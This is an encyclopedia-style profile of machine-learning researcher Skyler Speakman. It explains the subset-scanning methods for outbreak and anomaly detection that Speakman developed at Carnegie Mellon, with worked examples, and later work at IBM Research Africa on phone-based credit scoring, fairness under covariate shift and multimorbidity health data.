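# Skyler Speakman: from pattern detection at Carnegie Mellon to IBM Research Africa

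## Who is Skyler Speakman, and what does the career consist of?

Skyler Speakman is a machine-learning researcher who studies anomalous pattern detection, which means finding groups of records that are unusual taken together, even if no single record stands out. Speakman earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, working on fast search methods, mainly for disease surveillance, and then joined IBM Research Africa in Nairobi, Kenya. There, Speakman used the same methods to check machine-learning models for bias and faults.

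Outbreaks and faulty models pose a similar difficulty. A model that decides on loans can be accurate on average and still misjudge one group of applicants, such as young women. An auditor who compares women with men, and then young applicants with old ones, may find only two small gaps and miss the problem, because it affects applicants who are both young and female. With dozens of traits, there are far too many combinations to inspect by hand, and an auditor who inspects only a few has to guess where the trouble is. Speakman's methods instead search for the group whose results differ most from what is expected.

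### Career

Speakman's doctoral advisor was Daniel B. Neill, a computer scientist who taught at Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon's school of information systems and public policy, from 2006 to 2018 and then moved to New York University. Neill's academic CV lists Speakman among the Heinz College doctoral students, along with Edward McFowland III and Sriram Somanchi, who both became regular co-authors. The joint work Neill lists runs from a 2009 conference abstract on finding connected clusters of disease to a 2016 journal article. *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013) extended the approach to general tables of categorical data, and all three researchers gave Heinz College as their address.

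The year of Speakman's degree and the title of the thesis are harder to establish, because Neill's list of former students gives neither. Author notes in two journal papers narrow the date of departure a little. Speakman, McFowland and Neill (2015) still shared one address, Neill's Event and Pattern Detection Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. *Penalized Fast Subset Scanning* (Speakman, Somanchi and colleagues, 2016) lists a Carnegie Mellon post only for Neill. Its author note gives a University of Minnesota e-mail address for McFowland, and a private address and no employer for Speakman. The journal put the accepted version of that paper online in April 2015, so Speakman may have left the university around then, but authors can write such notes long before an issue appears, or revise them late.

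The starting date at IBM is also uncertain. The earliest dated evidence of the new post is *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring*, a paper on a lending problem that Speakman presented as a researcher at IBM Research Africa in December 2017. It was part of a workshop on machine learning for the developing world at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Speakman therefore probably moved to IBM between 2015 and the end of 2017. The connection with Neill, Speakman's former advisor, continued after the move, and in August 2018 Neill gave an invited webinar for IBM Research Africa on subset scanning. This technique, which is central to Speakman's work, searches for the group of records with the highest score.

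By late 2022 Speakman was leading a team. DS-I Africa, a consortium for health data science on the continent, introduced Speakman as head of IBM Research Africa's AI Sciences team in a speaker biography for its meeting of 29 October to 2 November 2022. The team was applying anomalous pattern detection to four questions about machine-learning models:

- bias, or whether a model treats some people worse than others
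- explainability, or why a model produces the output it does
- robustness, or how well a model copes with unusual or doctored inputs
- causality, or what brings an outcome about

A year later, for its meeting of 3 to 9 November 2023, DS-I Africa introduced Speakman as a research scientist and manager in Nairobi, and as co-principal investigator of MADIVA, a project on people in Africa with several illnesses at once. The new wording does not necessarily mean a change of job, since Speakman leads a team with the same speciality in both biographies.

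That is the last dated job title, and later evidence concerns the team and the employer. In September 2024 the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leader in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* profiled Celia Cintas, a frequent collaborator, as a member of the AI Science team in Kenya who was exploring subset scanning. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025), a paper on where language models encode political views, ethical outlooks and personality traits, lists Speakman last of five authors, at IBM Research Africa in Nairobi. Patent Leaderboard's *Skyler Speakman*, a compilation of US patent records, has nine IBM patents under Speakman's name up to September 2025. The newest, granted on 12 August 2025, covers a method of subgroup analysis in A/B testing (trials that compare two versions of something). Patents are a poor guide to present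 employment because years can pass between an invention and the grant. The 2025 paper is better evidence that Speakman was at IBM in Nairobi that year, but it doesn't show whether the management role continued.

### The Nairobi laboratory

IBM announced the laboratory in 2012 as its twelfth research facility and its first in Africa. Its first head, the artificial-intelligence researcher Osamuyimen Stewart, told Gomes (2013) that the early projects had to work with whatever infrastructure Nairobi already had. One used 36 low-resolution webcams in the business district to detect cars and compute their speed, then inferred the traffic on streets without cameras. Another extracted information about emergencies from Twitter and text messages and passed it to police and firefighters. The range of projects later widened. In Deep Learning Indaba's *Chief Scientist, IBM Research Africa*, a chief scientist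 who took office in May 2016 described work in Kenya on healthcare, inclusive financial services, the public sector, blockchain, and water and agriculture, alongside a second laboratory in South Africa. Speakman's group found most of its applied problems in finance and healthcare. In August 2025 the organisation ran workshops at that year's Indaba, a meeting of the African machine-learning community, according to IBM Research's *deep learning indaba 2025*.

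### What anomalous pattern detection is

Suppose that a health authority follows daily clinic visits in 40 districts, each of which expects 100 visits on an ordinary day. An infection starts to spread in ten adjoining districts and raises visits there by 12 per cent, so that each of the ten records 112 while the other thirty record 100. (Real counts would be noisier, but the arithmetic is easier to follow this way.)

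An official who checks the districts one by one will miss the infection. If visits follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, a district that averages 100 visits will record 112 or more by chance on about one day in eight. Across 40 districts, an alarm set at that level would go off about five times on a normal day. Checking the regional total does not help much either, because an excess as large as 4,120 visits against an expected 4,000 occurs by chance about once a month. The excess is much clearer when the ten affected districts are counted together. They record 1,120 visits against an expected 1,000, which would happen by chance on roughly one day in 10,000, or once in 27 years.

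Speakman and colleagues call the first approach "bottom-up" because it finds individual anomalies and then aggregates them, and the second "top-down" because it looks for a global trend and then tries to localise it. Subset scanning searches for the group itself, so it can detect both a small local rise and a broad one.

To search for the most unusual group, one needs a way of ranking groups. A score function is a formula that measures how strongly the data in a group depart from expectation. Speakman and colleagues use scores that compare two hypotheses. Under the first, nothing is happening and every location has its expected count. Under the second, some event has multiplied the expected counts inside the group by a common factor *q*, greater than 1. The score is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first, with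 *q* set to whatever value makes the ratio largest. For Poisson counts this comes to

F(S) = max over q > 1 of Σ [ xᵢ log q + μᵢ (1 − q) ],

where S is the group, the sum runs over the locations in it, xᵢ is the observed count at location *i* and μᵢ the expected one. The expected counts can come from a simple moving average of past days or from a forecast that adjusts for the season and the day of the week.

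In the clinic example, the best *q* for the ten affected districts is 1.12, which gives them a score of 6.93. Leaving out one of the ten lowers the score to 6.24. Adding an unaffected district lowers it to 6.32, because that district brings in 100 expected visits and no excess. The score is highest for exactly the right ten. Speakman and colleagues point out that if each district had a separate *q* instead of a shared one, any district even slightly above its expected count would raise the score, and the highest-scoring group would include many districts whose excess was only noise.

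A score based on the Poisson distribution is of little use when nobody knows what distribution the data follow. An alternative is to turn each observation into a p-value, here the share of normal background values at least as extreme as the one observed. If the authority has records of 1,000 ordinary days for a district, and visits reached 112 or more on 125 of them, then today's 112 has a p-value of 0.125. On ordinary days, p-values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so one or two districts in a group of ten should have p-values of 0.15 or less. In the example, all ten do. A non-parametric scan statistic scores a group by comparing the number of small p-values in it with the number expected by chance. It works on any kind of data for which someone has collected a normal background. McFowland and colleagues used such statistics for their categorical data.

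The same procedure works on neural networks, with nodes in place of districts. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units called nodes, and an activation is the number a node outputs for a given input. Each node's activations on a large set of ordinary inputs serve as its background, so its activation on a new input also has a p-value. An image altered to fool the network may shift many nodes slightly from their usual values and none very far, much as the infection did with the clinics. The scale is larger, since each language model that Cintas and colleagues examined has 32 layers, and each layer gives 4,096 activations for every word or word fragment.

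The search is difficult because there are so many possible groups. Every record is either in a group or out of it, so N records form 2^N possible groups (counting the empty one). For the 40 districts, that is about 1.1 trillion. A computer that scored a million groups a second would need almost 13 days to search one day's visits, and each additional district would double the time. With 100 districts, a computer that scored a billion groups a second would need about 40 trillion years. For one layer of 4,096 activations, the number of groups has more than 1,200 digits.

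A search this wide also changes what counts as surprising. The figure of one day in 10,000 applies to a group chosen before looking at the data. At that rate, an average of roughly 100 million of the 1.1 trillion groups will look that unusual by chance on an ordinary day, so an analyst has to compare today's highest score with the highest scores the same search finds on normal data.

Earlier methods made the computation manageable by searching fewer groups. Some scored only circular or rectangular regions, which suits a compact outbreak better than one that follows a river. Others used rules of thumb to move between promising groups, but could miss the best one. Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, proved that many common score functions have a property he called linear-time subset scanning, which lets a computer find the best of all 2^N groups by checking only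 N of them. For the clinics, that means checking 40 groups instead of a trillion. The shortcut works when any group of districts is allowed, but it can fail when the search has further conditions, such as requiring the districts to connect or favoring those close together. Speakman's doctoral papers deal with those conditions.

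## What did Speakman work on at Carnegie Mellon?

Speakman's doctoral research made Neill's fast search more useful for real outbreaks and similar events. With several co-authors, Speakman found ways to search only for connected groups, follow a group that changes from hour to hour, and favor some locations over others while keeping the search fast.

Speakman worked in Neill's Event and Pattern Detection Laboratory alongside McFowland and Somanchi. Somanchi also worked with Neill on detecting prostate cancer in images of tissue slides. Public money funded much of the research. Neill's CV lists a National Science Foundation grant of almost $500,000 for fast subset scanning from 2009 to 2013.

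### Ranking the records

All of Speakman's Carnegie Mellon papers build on a shortcut that Neill introduced in a 2008 conference abstract, *Fast and Flexible Outbreak Detection by Linear-Time Subset Scanning*. The full proof followed in the 2012 article. For many score functions, one can rank the records by a priority, a number that depends on each record alone, so that the best group always consists of the records at the top of the ranking. For counts, the priority is the observed count divided by the expected count. A computer therefore sorts the records, scores the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and keeps the best result.

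The Poisson score from the clinic example takes a simple form once the best value of *q* is put into it. If C is the total observed count in a group and B the total expected count, then

F = C ln(C/B) + B − C

when C is greater than B, and zero otherwise. Suppose that four districts called North, East, South and West record 30, 14, 9 and 8 cases against expected counts of 20, 10, 10 and 10. Their ratios are 1.5, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.8, so they are already in order of priority.

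| Group | Observed (C) | Expected (B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30 | 20 | 2.16 |
| North, East | 44 | 30 | 2.85 |
| North, East, South | 53 | 40 | 1.91 |
| All four | 61 | 50 | 1.13 |

North and East win after four checks, although four districts can form 15 groups.

The group of North and South, which scores 1.23, shows why the other 11 groups cannot have the highest score. It includes South but leaves out East, which has a higher ratio. Dropping South raises the score to 2.16, and adding East raises it to 1.91. Neill proved that whenever a group leaves out a record with a higher ratio than one it includes, at least one of these two changes leaves the score as high or higher. Here, the average of the two changed groups has 41.5 observed cases against 30 expected, which gives a higher score than the original 39 against 30. Because the score function is convex, the score at that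 average cannot exceed the higher of the two changed groups' scores, so at least one of them must score as high as the original or higher. Repeating the argument always leads to a group with no gaps in the ranking.

The search took about 0.04 seconds per day of real hospital data from the 97 zip codes of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Neill estimated that checking every group would take more than 10^20 years. However, the group it selected could consist of one zip code in the north-west corner of the county and another in the south-east. Neill's own remedy was to search separately within the neighborhood of each location, made up of the location and a fixed number of its nearest neighbors. In simulations, this detected outbreaks two days earlier than a search over circles. It is less suitable for a waterborne illness spreading along a river, because a neighborhood large enough to contain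 the whole affected stretch also contains many places away from the water.

### Connected groups

*Scalable Detection of Anomalous Patterns With Connectivity Constraints* (Speakman, McFowland and Neill, 2015) addresses the river problem with an algorithm called GraphScan. The algorithm treats the map as a network linking neighboring zip codes and finds the highest-scoring connected group.

The ranking alone cannot do this. In an example of Neill's, three outer places each border only a fourth place in the middle. Two of the outer places have 10 cases each where 1 was expected, the third has 10 where 10 were expected, and the middle has none where 1 was expected. The highest-scoring connected group is the two badly affected places plus the middle one that joins them, with a score of 20.9. But the middle place ranks last, so a search that works down the list adds it only after the third outer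 place, and all four together score only 8.1.

GraphScan instead builds groups by moving from neighbor to neighbor, and it narrows the search in two ways. First, it discards a group if part of it could be removed without disconnecting the rest and an excluded neighbor has a higher ratio than that part, because removing the part or adding the neighbor would score at least as high. The middle place in the example passes this test because removing it would disconnect the group. Second, GraphScan uses the plain ranking to calculate the highest score a half-built group could reach if connections did not matter. If that is below the score of a connected group it has already found, it abandons every group that would grow from the half-built one. Neither step can lose the best score, so the result is exact.

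FlexScan, an earlier method by Tango and Takahashi, checks every connected group within a neighborhood. GraphScan was over 450,000 times faster with neighborhoods of 30 locations, and FlexScan could not handle larger ones in practice. Calculating the highest possible score made GraphScan about 50 times faster again at 50 locations.

Speakman and colleagues compared their method's detection performance with that of circular search and the upper level set scan, a fast method that can miss the best group. They did not include FlexScan in this test. FlexScan searches almost the same groups as their method, except that it requires each group to include the central location of its neighborhood. They describe the effect of this difference on detection as negligible, so their method's advantage over FlexScan is speed.

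The test used two years of emergency department records from ten Allegheny County hospitals, which averaged 44 respiratory cases a day. The researchers added simulated outbreaks that grew over 14 days in six regions, three along rivers and three along interstate highways, with 200 outbreaks per region. They allowed each method one false alarm a month. With neighborhoods of 15 locations, GraphScan detected the river outbreaks 2.00 days earlier than circular search and caught 29.1 per cent more of them. It detected the highway outbreaks 1.97 days earlier and missed fewer than half as many as circular search did. The upper level set scan did about as well as GraphScan with small neighborhoods but worse with 15 locations. On the hospital data, the upper level set scan found the highest-scoring group only 1.1 per cent of the time.

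These gains over circles partly result from the test design, since all six regions were long and connected, the kind of shape GraphScan searches for. Speakman and colleagues also acknowledge that real outbreaks do not grow by a steady amount each day.

In the worst case, GraphScan's running time still grows exponentially. On the hospital data, each extra location in a neighborhood multiplied the time by about 1.2, whereas an exhaustive search would double it. In a test on random networks of 200 nodes, where each pair had a 5 per cent chance of a link, GraphScan took an average of 135 seconds on 97.8 per cent of the networks but more than an hour on each of the rest. The slowest networks have just enough links to connect their nodes, because sparser networks have few connected groups to check, and in much denser ones the connection requirement rules out very little.

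### Groups that change over time

GraphScan looks for one group over a whole period, but a contaminant in a water system reaches new pipes every hour. In 2013 Speakman, Zhang and Neill, in *Dynamic Pattern Detection with Temporal Consistency and Connectivity Constraints*, presented the Dynamic Subset Scan, which lets the group change while discouraging sudden jumps. (Yating Zhang was a master's student at Heinz College.)

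In the paper's model, every pipe junction has a simple sensor that either triggers or stays silent. In the easier of two settings, a sensor triggers 90 per cent of the time in contaminated water and 10 per cent of the time in clean water. A group's score is the sum of its sensors' values, which in this setting are ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, for a triggered sensor and about −2.20 for a silent one.

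Because the score is a sum, the method can easily add a bonus or penalty for each junction based on the hours before and after. In one illustration, a junction that was contaminated an hour ago has a 97 per cent chance of being contaminated now, and any other junction has an 18 per cent chance. The paper's formula then gives a junction a bonus of 5.17 if it belongs to the group in both the previous and the following hour, a bonus of 0.17 if it belongs in only one of them, and a penalty of 4.83 if it belongs in neither. A silent sensor between two contaminated hours has a total of +2.97, so the method keeps it in the group and treats the silence as a fault. A lone alarm with nothing before or after has a total of −2.63, so the method leaves it out. The full version also accounts for how many neighboring junctions are contaminated.

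Each hour's bonuses depend on the groups chosen for the adjacent hours, and those hours' bonuses depend on it in turn. The algorithm starts by solving every hour separately. It then revises one hour at a time, keeps a revision only if the total score rises, and stops when no change to a single hour helps. The result is a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall. Restarting the search several times makes a better result more likely.

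The groups also have to be connected, and GraphScan became too slow at around 250 nodes. Speakman and colleagues wrote a faster approximation, Additive GraphScan, which repeatedly joins high-scoring nodes along the lowest-weight paths between them. On average, the groups it found scored at least 99.1 per cent as high as the exact ones. With this approximation, the Dynamic Subset Scan processed networks of 500 nodes in about 4.1 seconds and one of more than 12,000 nodes in about half an hour.

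The main test used 200 simulated contaminations, each lasting 12 hours, in a network of 129 junctions. The researchers compared the new method, a dynamic scan, with a static scan, which keeps the same group throughout, and an independent scan, which treats every hour separately. With the better sensors, the static and dynamic scans detected contamination about equally fast. With weaker sensors, which were right only 80 per cent of the time, the dynamic scan was fastest, taking 6.62 hours on average at a threshold that produced no false alarms in about three months of clean data. The independent scan did badly because it fitted its groups to random errors.

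The dynamic scan had a clearer advantage in finding where a contamination began. By the twelfth hour, the static scan's group included 99.5 per cent of the source junctions, but only 14.4 per cent of the junctions in that group were sources. The dynamic scan did much better because it could use later readings to correct its results for the first hour. These results depend on the operator knowing the sensors' error rates. The researchers also tuned the bonuses on 100 other simulated contaminations from the same network, and a real water company might not have comparable data.

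### Bonuses and penalties for counts

Bonuses are harder to add when the data are counts of patients, because in the formula C ln(C/B) + B − C, the amount a district adds depends on which other districts are in the group. A bonus or penalty can also make the ranking useless. In an example from the 2016 paper on penalized fast subset scanning, every record carries a penalty of 1. Record 1 has 5 cases against 2 expected, and records 2 and 3 each have 68 against 55. If only records 1 and 2 exist, the best group is record 1 alone, with a score of 0.58, so record 1 would have to rank above record 2. Adding record 3 makes records 2 and 3 the best group, with a score of 0.86, which would require the opposite order, so no single ranking works in both cases.

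Speakman and colleagues solved this by going back to *q*, the factor by which an event multiplies the expected counts. The best *q* depends on the whole group, so the records can't be scored independently while *q* varies. Once *q* is fixed, each record contributes its own term from the original Poisson formula, x ln q + μ(1 − q), whatever else is in the group. The group's score is the sum of these terms and the records' bonuses or penalties. The best group for that *q* is all the records with a positive total.

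The remaining step is to find the right *q*, which takes only a limited number of checks. As *q* increases, a record's contribution rises to a single peak and then falls, so it is positive over at most one range of values. In the example, record 1's contribution is positive only when *q* is between about 1.48 and 3.9, and the contributions of records 2 and 3 are positive only when *q* is between about 1.10 and 1.38. That leaves two groups to score, record 1 alone and records 2 and 3 together. In general, the ranges for N records have at most 2N endpoints, and the best group can change only at an endpoint, so the computer has to score at most 2N groups.

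If a record has a prior probability p of being affected, its bonus should be ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when p is above one half. The paper uses these bonuses to favor compact outbreaks. *Scalable Detection of Irregular Disease Clusters Using Soft Compactness Constraints*, a 2011 abstract, had already pointed out that Neill's neighborhood search treats every group within a neighborhood as equally likely. The penalized version gives the center of the neighborhood a bonus of *h* and reduces it steadily with distance, down to −*h* at the edge. With *h* = 2, the prior probability is about 88 per cent at the center and 12 per cent at the edge. Setting *h* to zero gives Neill's original search, and a very large *h* amounts to searching over circles.

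The researchers tested the method on the same hospital data, now allowing one false alarm a year. In simulated outbreaks of five to ten zip codes, the unpenalized search depended heavily on a good choice of neighborhood size, while the penalized search worked well over a wide range of sizes. The penalized search also detected scattered outbreaks better, even though its bonuses favor compact ones. According to Speakman and colleagues, this is because the unpenalized search often gives high scores to random scattered groups on ordinary days, which raises the threshold that a real outbreak has to pass.

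A more realistic test used 82 simulated anthrax releases from a model that accounts for wind and weather. When the hospitals in the system saw every victim, the penalized and circular searches detected attacks at similar rates, but the circular search located the affected area less accurately. When half of the victims went to hospitals outside the system, the penalized search also detected more attacks. About 40 simulated attacks were enough to choose a good value of *h*. The search took 40 to 50 milliseconds per day of data, about as long as the simpler methods.

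The main restriction is that a bonus can depend on the individual record but not on the rest of the group. The method can favor zip codes near a center but cannot directly penalize a group for having an awkward shape. It also assumes that the counts are independent apart from the shared factor *q*. The editor in chief chose the paper for an invited session on the journal's best work. *Support vector subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Fitzpatrick, Ni and Neill, 2020) built on the method by combining it with a support vector machine, a standard technique for drawing a boundary between two classes, to find localized patterns with irregular shapes.

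### From maps to tables

McFowland was first author of the 2013 paper on the Fast Generalized Subset Scan, with Speakman second and Neill third. Unlike the earlier work, the method doesn't use a map. The data are a table of records, such as shipping containers, with attributes such as country of origin, contents and weight. The method looks for a group of similar records and, at the same time, for the attributes that make them unusual. McFowland and colleagues give the example of pineapple shipments from one country in which smugglers have hollowed out the fruit and filled it with drugs. The containers are all slightly too heavy, but none would arouse suspicion on its own.

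The method first fits a Bayesian network (a model of which attributes depend on which) to ordinary data. It then calculates how likely each entry in a new table is, given related entries in the same record, and converts that likelihood into a p-value. Next, it scores blocks of records and attributes with a non-parametric scan statistic. For example, suppose 15 of the 100 entries in a block have p-values below 0.05, when chance would give about five. One of the paper's two score functions divides the excess of 10 by the standard deviation of 2.18, which gives a score of 4.6. The method tries many thresholds besides 0.05, so it can detect a few extreme entries or many mildly unusual ones.

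Neill's ranking shortcut makes the search practical. For a fixed set of attributes it quickly finds the best records, and for those records it quickly finds the best attributes, so the algorithm alternates between the two until the score stops rising. Neill explains in *Subset Scanning for Event and Pattern Detection* that this reaches only a local maximum, so the algorithm has to restart several times to look for a better one.

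McFowland and colleagues tested the method on customs records, emergency department visits and computer network intrusions. It ran faster and detected more anomalies than three competing algorithms on large tables with many attributes. It normally needs training data free of the anomalies it is meant to find. This first version handled only categorical attributes, so a continuous measurement such as weight had to be divided into categories.

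## What did Speakman work on in lending, fairness and health at IBM Research Africa?

Speakman's first documented project in Nairobi was on credit scoring. It dealt with a model that has to assess people unlike those in its training data. The project did not use subset scanning, but he returned to searching for unusual groups in his later health work.

### Credit scores from phone records

Many people in East Africa have no formal credit history but send and receive money by phone. Banks and network operators use these transactions to decide who gets a small, short-term loan without collateral. According to Quartz's *The most impactful AI research isn't happening in Silicon Valley*, published the week of the 2017 workshop, Speakman was building a credit score solely from transactions on M-Pesa, Kenya's main mobile-money service. The loans were for about $50, and banks that IBM would not name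 were already using the system. Speakman had doubts, asking, "can we really capture someone's character with this type of information?"

The workshop talk concerned a lender entering a new country. The lender can see the phone records of customers there, but nobody has yet taken out a loan, so it has no repayment records to train a model on and does not know which customers will borrow. Speakman was first author of the full paper, with Sridharan and Markus as co-authors. It appeared in 2018 at COMPASS, a conference on computing and sustainable societies.

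The lender could train a model in its original country and use it in the new one, but the two populations may differ, a problem known as covariate shift. Coston, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, a paper that Speakman co-wrote, describe the usual correction. Each training record receives a weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is how common people with features *x* are in the original population and q(x) is how common they are in the new one. Mistakes on heavily weighted records then cost the model more during training. To estimate the ratio, a second model learns to tell original records from new ones. The correction matters most for simple models and limited data, because such models fit the commonest kinds of people best. It assumes that people with the same features are equally likely to repay in both places.

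Here the lender cannot calculate q(x), because the new population consists of borrowers who do not exist yet. Speakman proposed to learn about them from three other populations:

- all mobile-money customers in the original country
- the customers there who chose to borrow
- all mobile-money customers in the new country

Suppose the original country has equal numbers of light and heavy users. One in ten light users borrows, and 70 per cent of those borrowers repay. Three in ten heavy users borrow, and 90 per cent of them repay. Of every 1,000 customers, 50 light users and 150 heavy users then borrow, and 85 per cent of these 200 borrowers repay. In the new country, 800 of every 1,000 customers are light users.

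If each type of customer borrows as often as before, the new country will have 80 light and 60 heavy borrowers, and about 79 per cent will repay. Expecting 85 per cent again would therefore be too optimistic. If the lender weighted its old borrowers to resemble all customers in the new country, it would expect 74 per cent, which is too low because heavy users borrow more often. In this simple case, the correct weights for old borrowers are 1.6 for light users (800 divided by 500) and 0.4 for heavy users (200 divided by 500). The lender has to assume that similar customers in the two countries are equally likely to borrow and equally likely to repay, and it can't check either assumption before it starts lending.

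Coston and colleagues later tested the ordinary correction, without the step for unknown borrowers, on data modeled on a commercial lender's records from two East African countries. The features included airtime use and money sent and received over six months. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who repaid above a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In the new country, the original country's model scored 0.642 without the correction and 0.639 with it. A model trained on the new country's own records reached only 0.658, so there was little accuracy to gain. The three-population method could still matter where borrowers differ more from other customers.

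Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) criticize this line of research in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, drawing on nine months of fieldwork in Nairobi in 2025 with four startups and 30 interviewees. They describe Speakman's project as deploying a phone-based credit product in a country without training data, and place it in an "inclusionist" tradition that focuses on extending digital credit to people with little data. They accept that such work shows what is technically effective, but argue that it neglects how lenders build these systems in practice, local habits of trust and borrowing, and the power of Safaricom, the company behind M-Pesa.

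The harms that Mwesigwa and colleagues report from Kenya are a reason not to treat wider access to credit as a success in itself. Digital lenders there face accusations of charging more than 100 per cent interest a year and shaming debtors in public, and default rates have reached 40 per cent. By 2020 credit bureaus held negative listings on more than 2.6 million people, about 15 per cent of whom owed less than $2. The researchers do not attribute any of this to Speakman's system, but their findings cast doubt on its assumptions. Some borrowers change SIM cards to manage their debts, which separates the person from the phone record, and the same record may not imply the same risk where credit customs differ.

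### Fairness when the protected attribute is missing

The main purpose of Coston's paper was to make a transferred model fair as well as accurate. Amanda Coston, the first author, was then at both IBM Research and Carnegie Mellon. Kush Varshney and three other co-authors worked at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. Speakman was the only author in Nairobi. The lending example followed Speakman's earlier project.

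A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex or race, that a decision should not discriminate on. Legal restrictions often prevent companies from collecting it, and so from checking their models for discrimination. Coston and colleagues considered cases where the attribute is available for only one of two populations, either the one the model was trained on or the new one where it is used. They aimed to give each group a similar average score in the new population.

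If only the original data contain the attribute, their method starts with the usual weights and changes them only as much as needed to make the weighted share of good outcomes nearly the same in every group. Each group's total weight stays fixed. For example, if young men repay less often than older women, the method can move weight from young men who defaulted to young men who repaid. A setting called δ limits the remaining difference between groups. They call this method prevalence-constrained covariate shift.

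Target-fair covariate shift handles the case where only the new data contain the attribute. It trains a model, scores people in the new population and measures the differences between the groups' average scores. It then adjusts the weights on the original records to reduce a combination of prediction error and these differences, trains the model again, and repeats, usually a few hundred times. A setting called λ controls how much fairness counts.

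The lending test compared four groups (men and women, each split into under 35 and 35 or over) and approved anyone with a score above 0.75. A second test used a 2015 US government survey to predict whether annual healthcare costs would be high or low. It treated people who earned less than $21,000 as an insurer's existing market and everyone else as the new one, and compared black and white men and women. The gap in the table is the largest difference, in percentage points, between any two groups in the share of people above the cut-off.

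| Method | Lending: AUC | Lending: gap | Health costs: AUC | Health costs: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the new population | 0.658 | 14.5 | 0.800 | 27.7 |
| Transferred without adjustment | 0.642 | 8.1 | 0.799 | 30.2 |
| Ordinary reweighting | 0.639 | 7.2 | 0.786 | 21.1 |
| Existing fairness correction | 0.640 | 7.7 | 0.799 | 18.5 |
| Prevalence-constrained | 0.630 | 3.3 | 0.788 | 14.3 |
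| Target-fair | 0.639 | 4.4 | 0.708 | 3.4 |

In lending, both new methods cut the gap by almost half or more with little loss of accuracy. In the health test, the target-fair method nearly removed the gap, but its AUC fell sharply. The researchers had set λ very high in that test to show how much parity was possible.

Equal scores are only one idea of fairness. In the new lending market, women aged 35 or over had good outcomes 9.2 percentage points more often than men under 35. A lender that approves both groups at the same rate will therefore refuse some women who would have repaid or accept more men who will not repay. IBM obtained a US patent on the work in September 2022, *Enhancing fairness in transfer learning for machine learning models* (Chakraborty, Coston and colleagues, 2022), with the same seven people as inventors.

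### Linking separate surveys

Health researchers in Africa often have several small surveys with different participants and questions, so they cannot simply merge them. In *Prediction of neonatal mortality in Sub-Saharan African countries using data-level linkage* (2020), first author Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of IBM Research Africa and co-authors Celia Cintas, Speakman and Komminist Weldemariam tried to combine such surveys to predict newborn deaths.

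Their method first compresses each record in both surveys into the same number of values. The most successful version used autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress a record and rebuild it. For each record in one survey, the method finds the closest records in the other, takes the median of their answers, and adds these medians to the original record as extra features.

A small Ethiopian survey gave an AUC of 0.459 on its own, slightly worse than guessing. Linking it to a larger Ethiopian survey raised the AUC to 0.900, and linking it to one from Ghana gave 0.941. Linking it to random records gave between 0.494 and 0.645, and the two other ways of compressing the data gave at most 0.693.

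Gains this large warrant caution. Deaths typically made up only 2 to 4 per cent of records, and the two-page paper gives no margins of error. The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder on each survey, and the method does not ensure that the compressed values mean the same thing in both. Two records can therefore have similar compressed values without describing similar families, and it is unclear why a survey from Ghana should help more than one from Ethiopia. In the talk *Practical Machine learning for developing countries*, Wayua (2020), a senior manager at IBM Research, presented survey linkage alongside Speakman's lending method and warned that putting such models into practice was still hard.

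### Finding subgroups in tables

Tadesse also led work with Cintas, William Ogallo and Speakman on automatic stratification, their name for an approach to finding groups of people whose outcomes differ from the average. It applies subset scanning to a table, using the average rate in the whole dataset as the expected rate for every group. With many features, the search becomes slow and can return groups that are hard to describe.

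Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues (2022), in *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups*, therefore select the most promising features first. For each value of a feature, such as "smoker", they calculate

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc)),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who have that value, with and without the outcome, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for everyone else. If 20 of 100 smokers have an illness and 5 of 100 other people do, Y is 0.37. Zero would mean no association. The method then uses the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to rank highest the features whose values differ most unevenly in their association with the outcome.

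The researchers tested this on hospital records with 41 features and insurance claims with 109. The method ranked the features on average 81 and 104 times faster than six existing methods. In the insurance data, searching only the top 20 features took one-sixteenth of the time of a full search, and at least 93 per cent of the people found by either search were found by both. The method assesses features one at a time, though, so it could discard two that matter only in combination, such as age and sex in a model that misjudges only young women.

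### MADIVA and a study of multiple illnesses

MADIVA applies automatic stratification to multimorbidity, the presence of two or more chronic illnesses in one person. The project covers about 117,000 people in 31 villages around Agincourt and Bushbuckridge in rural South Africa, and about 90,000 in two informal settlements in Nairobi. *Leveraging data science to understand and address multimorbidity in sub-Saharan Africa* (Glover, Osler and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's plans to link surveys, clinic records and genetic data, build models that predict risk, and design dashboards for clinics and researchers. The US National Institutes of Health and the South African Medical Research Council fund the project.

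DS-I Africa gave Speakman the title of co-principal investigator in 2023, but Speakman did not lead the project as a whole. The consortium's project page, *Multimorbidity in Africa*, lists Scott Hazelhurst of the University of the Witwatersrand as contact investigator and Catherine Kyobutungi, Michèle Ramsay and Stephen Tollman as the other principal investigators. Glover and colleagues credit Speakman with analysis and supervision, but not with conceiving the project or raising its funds. The title probably refers to a senior role in one part of it. *Data Resource Profile* (Ohene-Kwofie, Masilela and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 description of the project's data, does not list Speakman as an author. This omission is weak evidence of a departure, since most of the paper's authors worked on data management.

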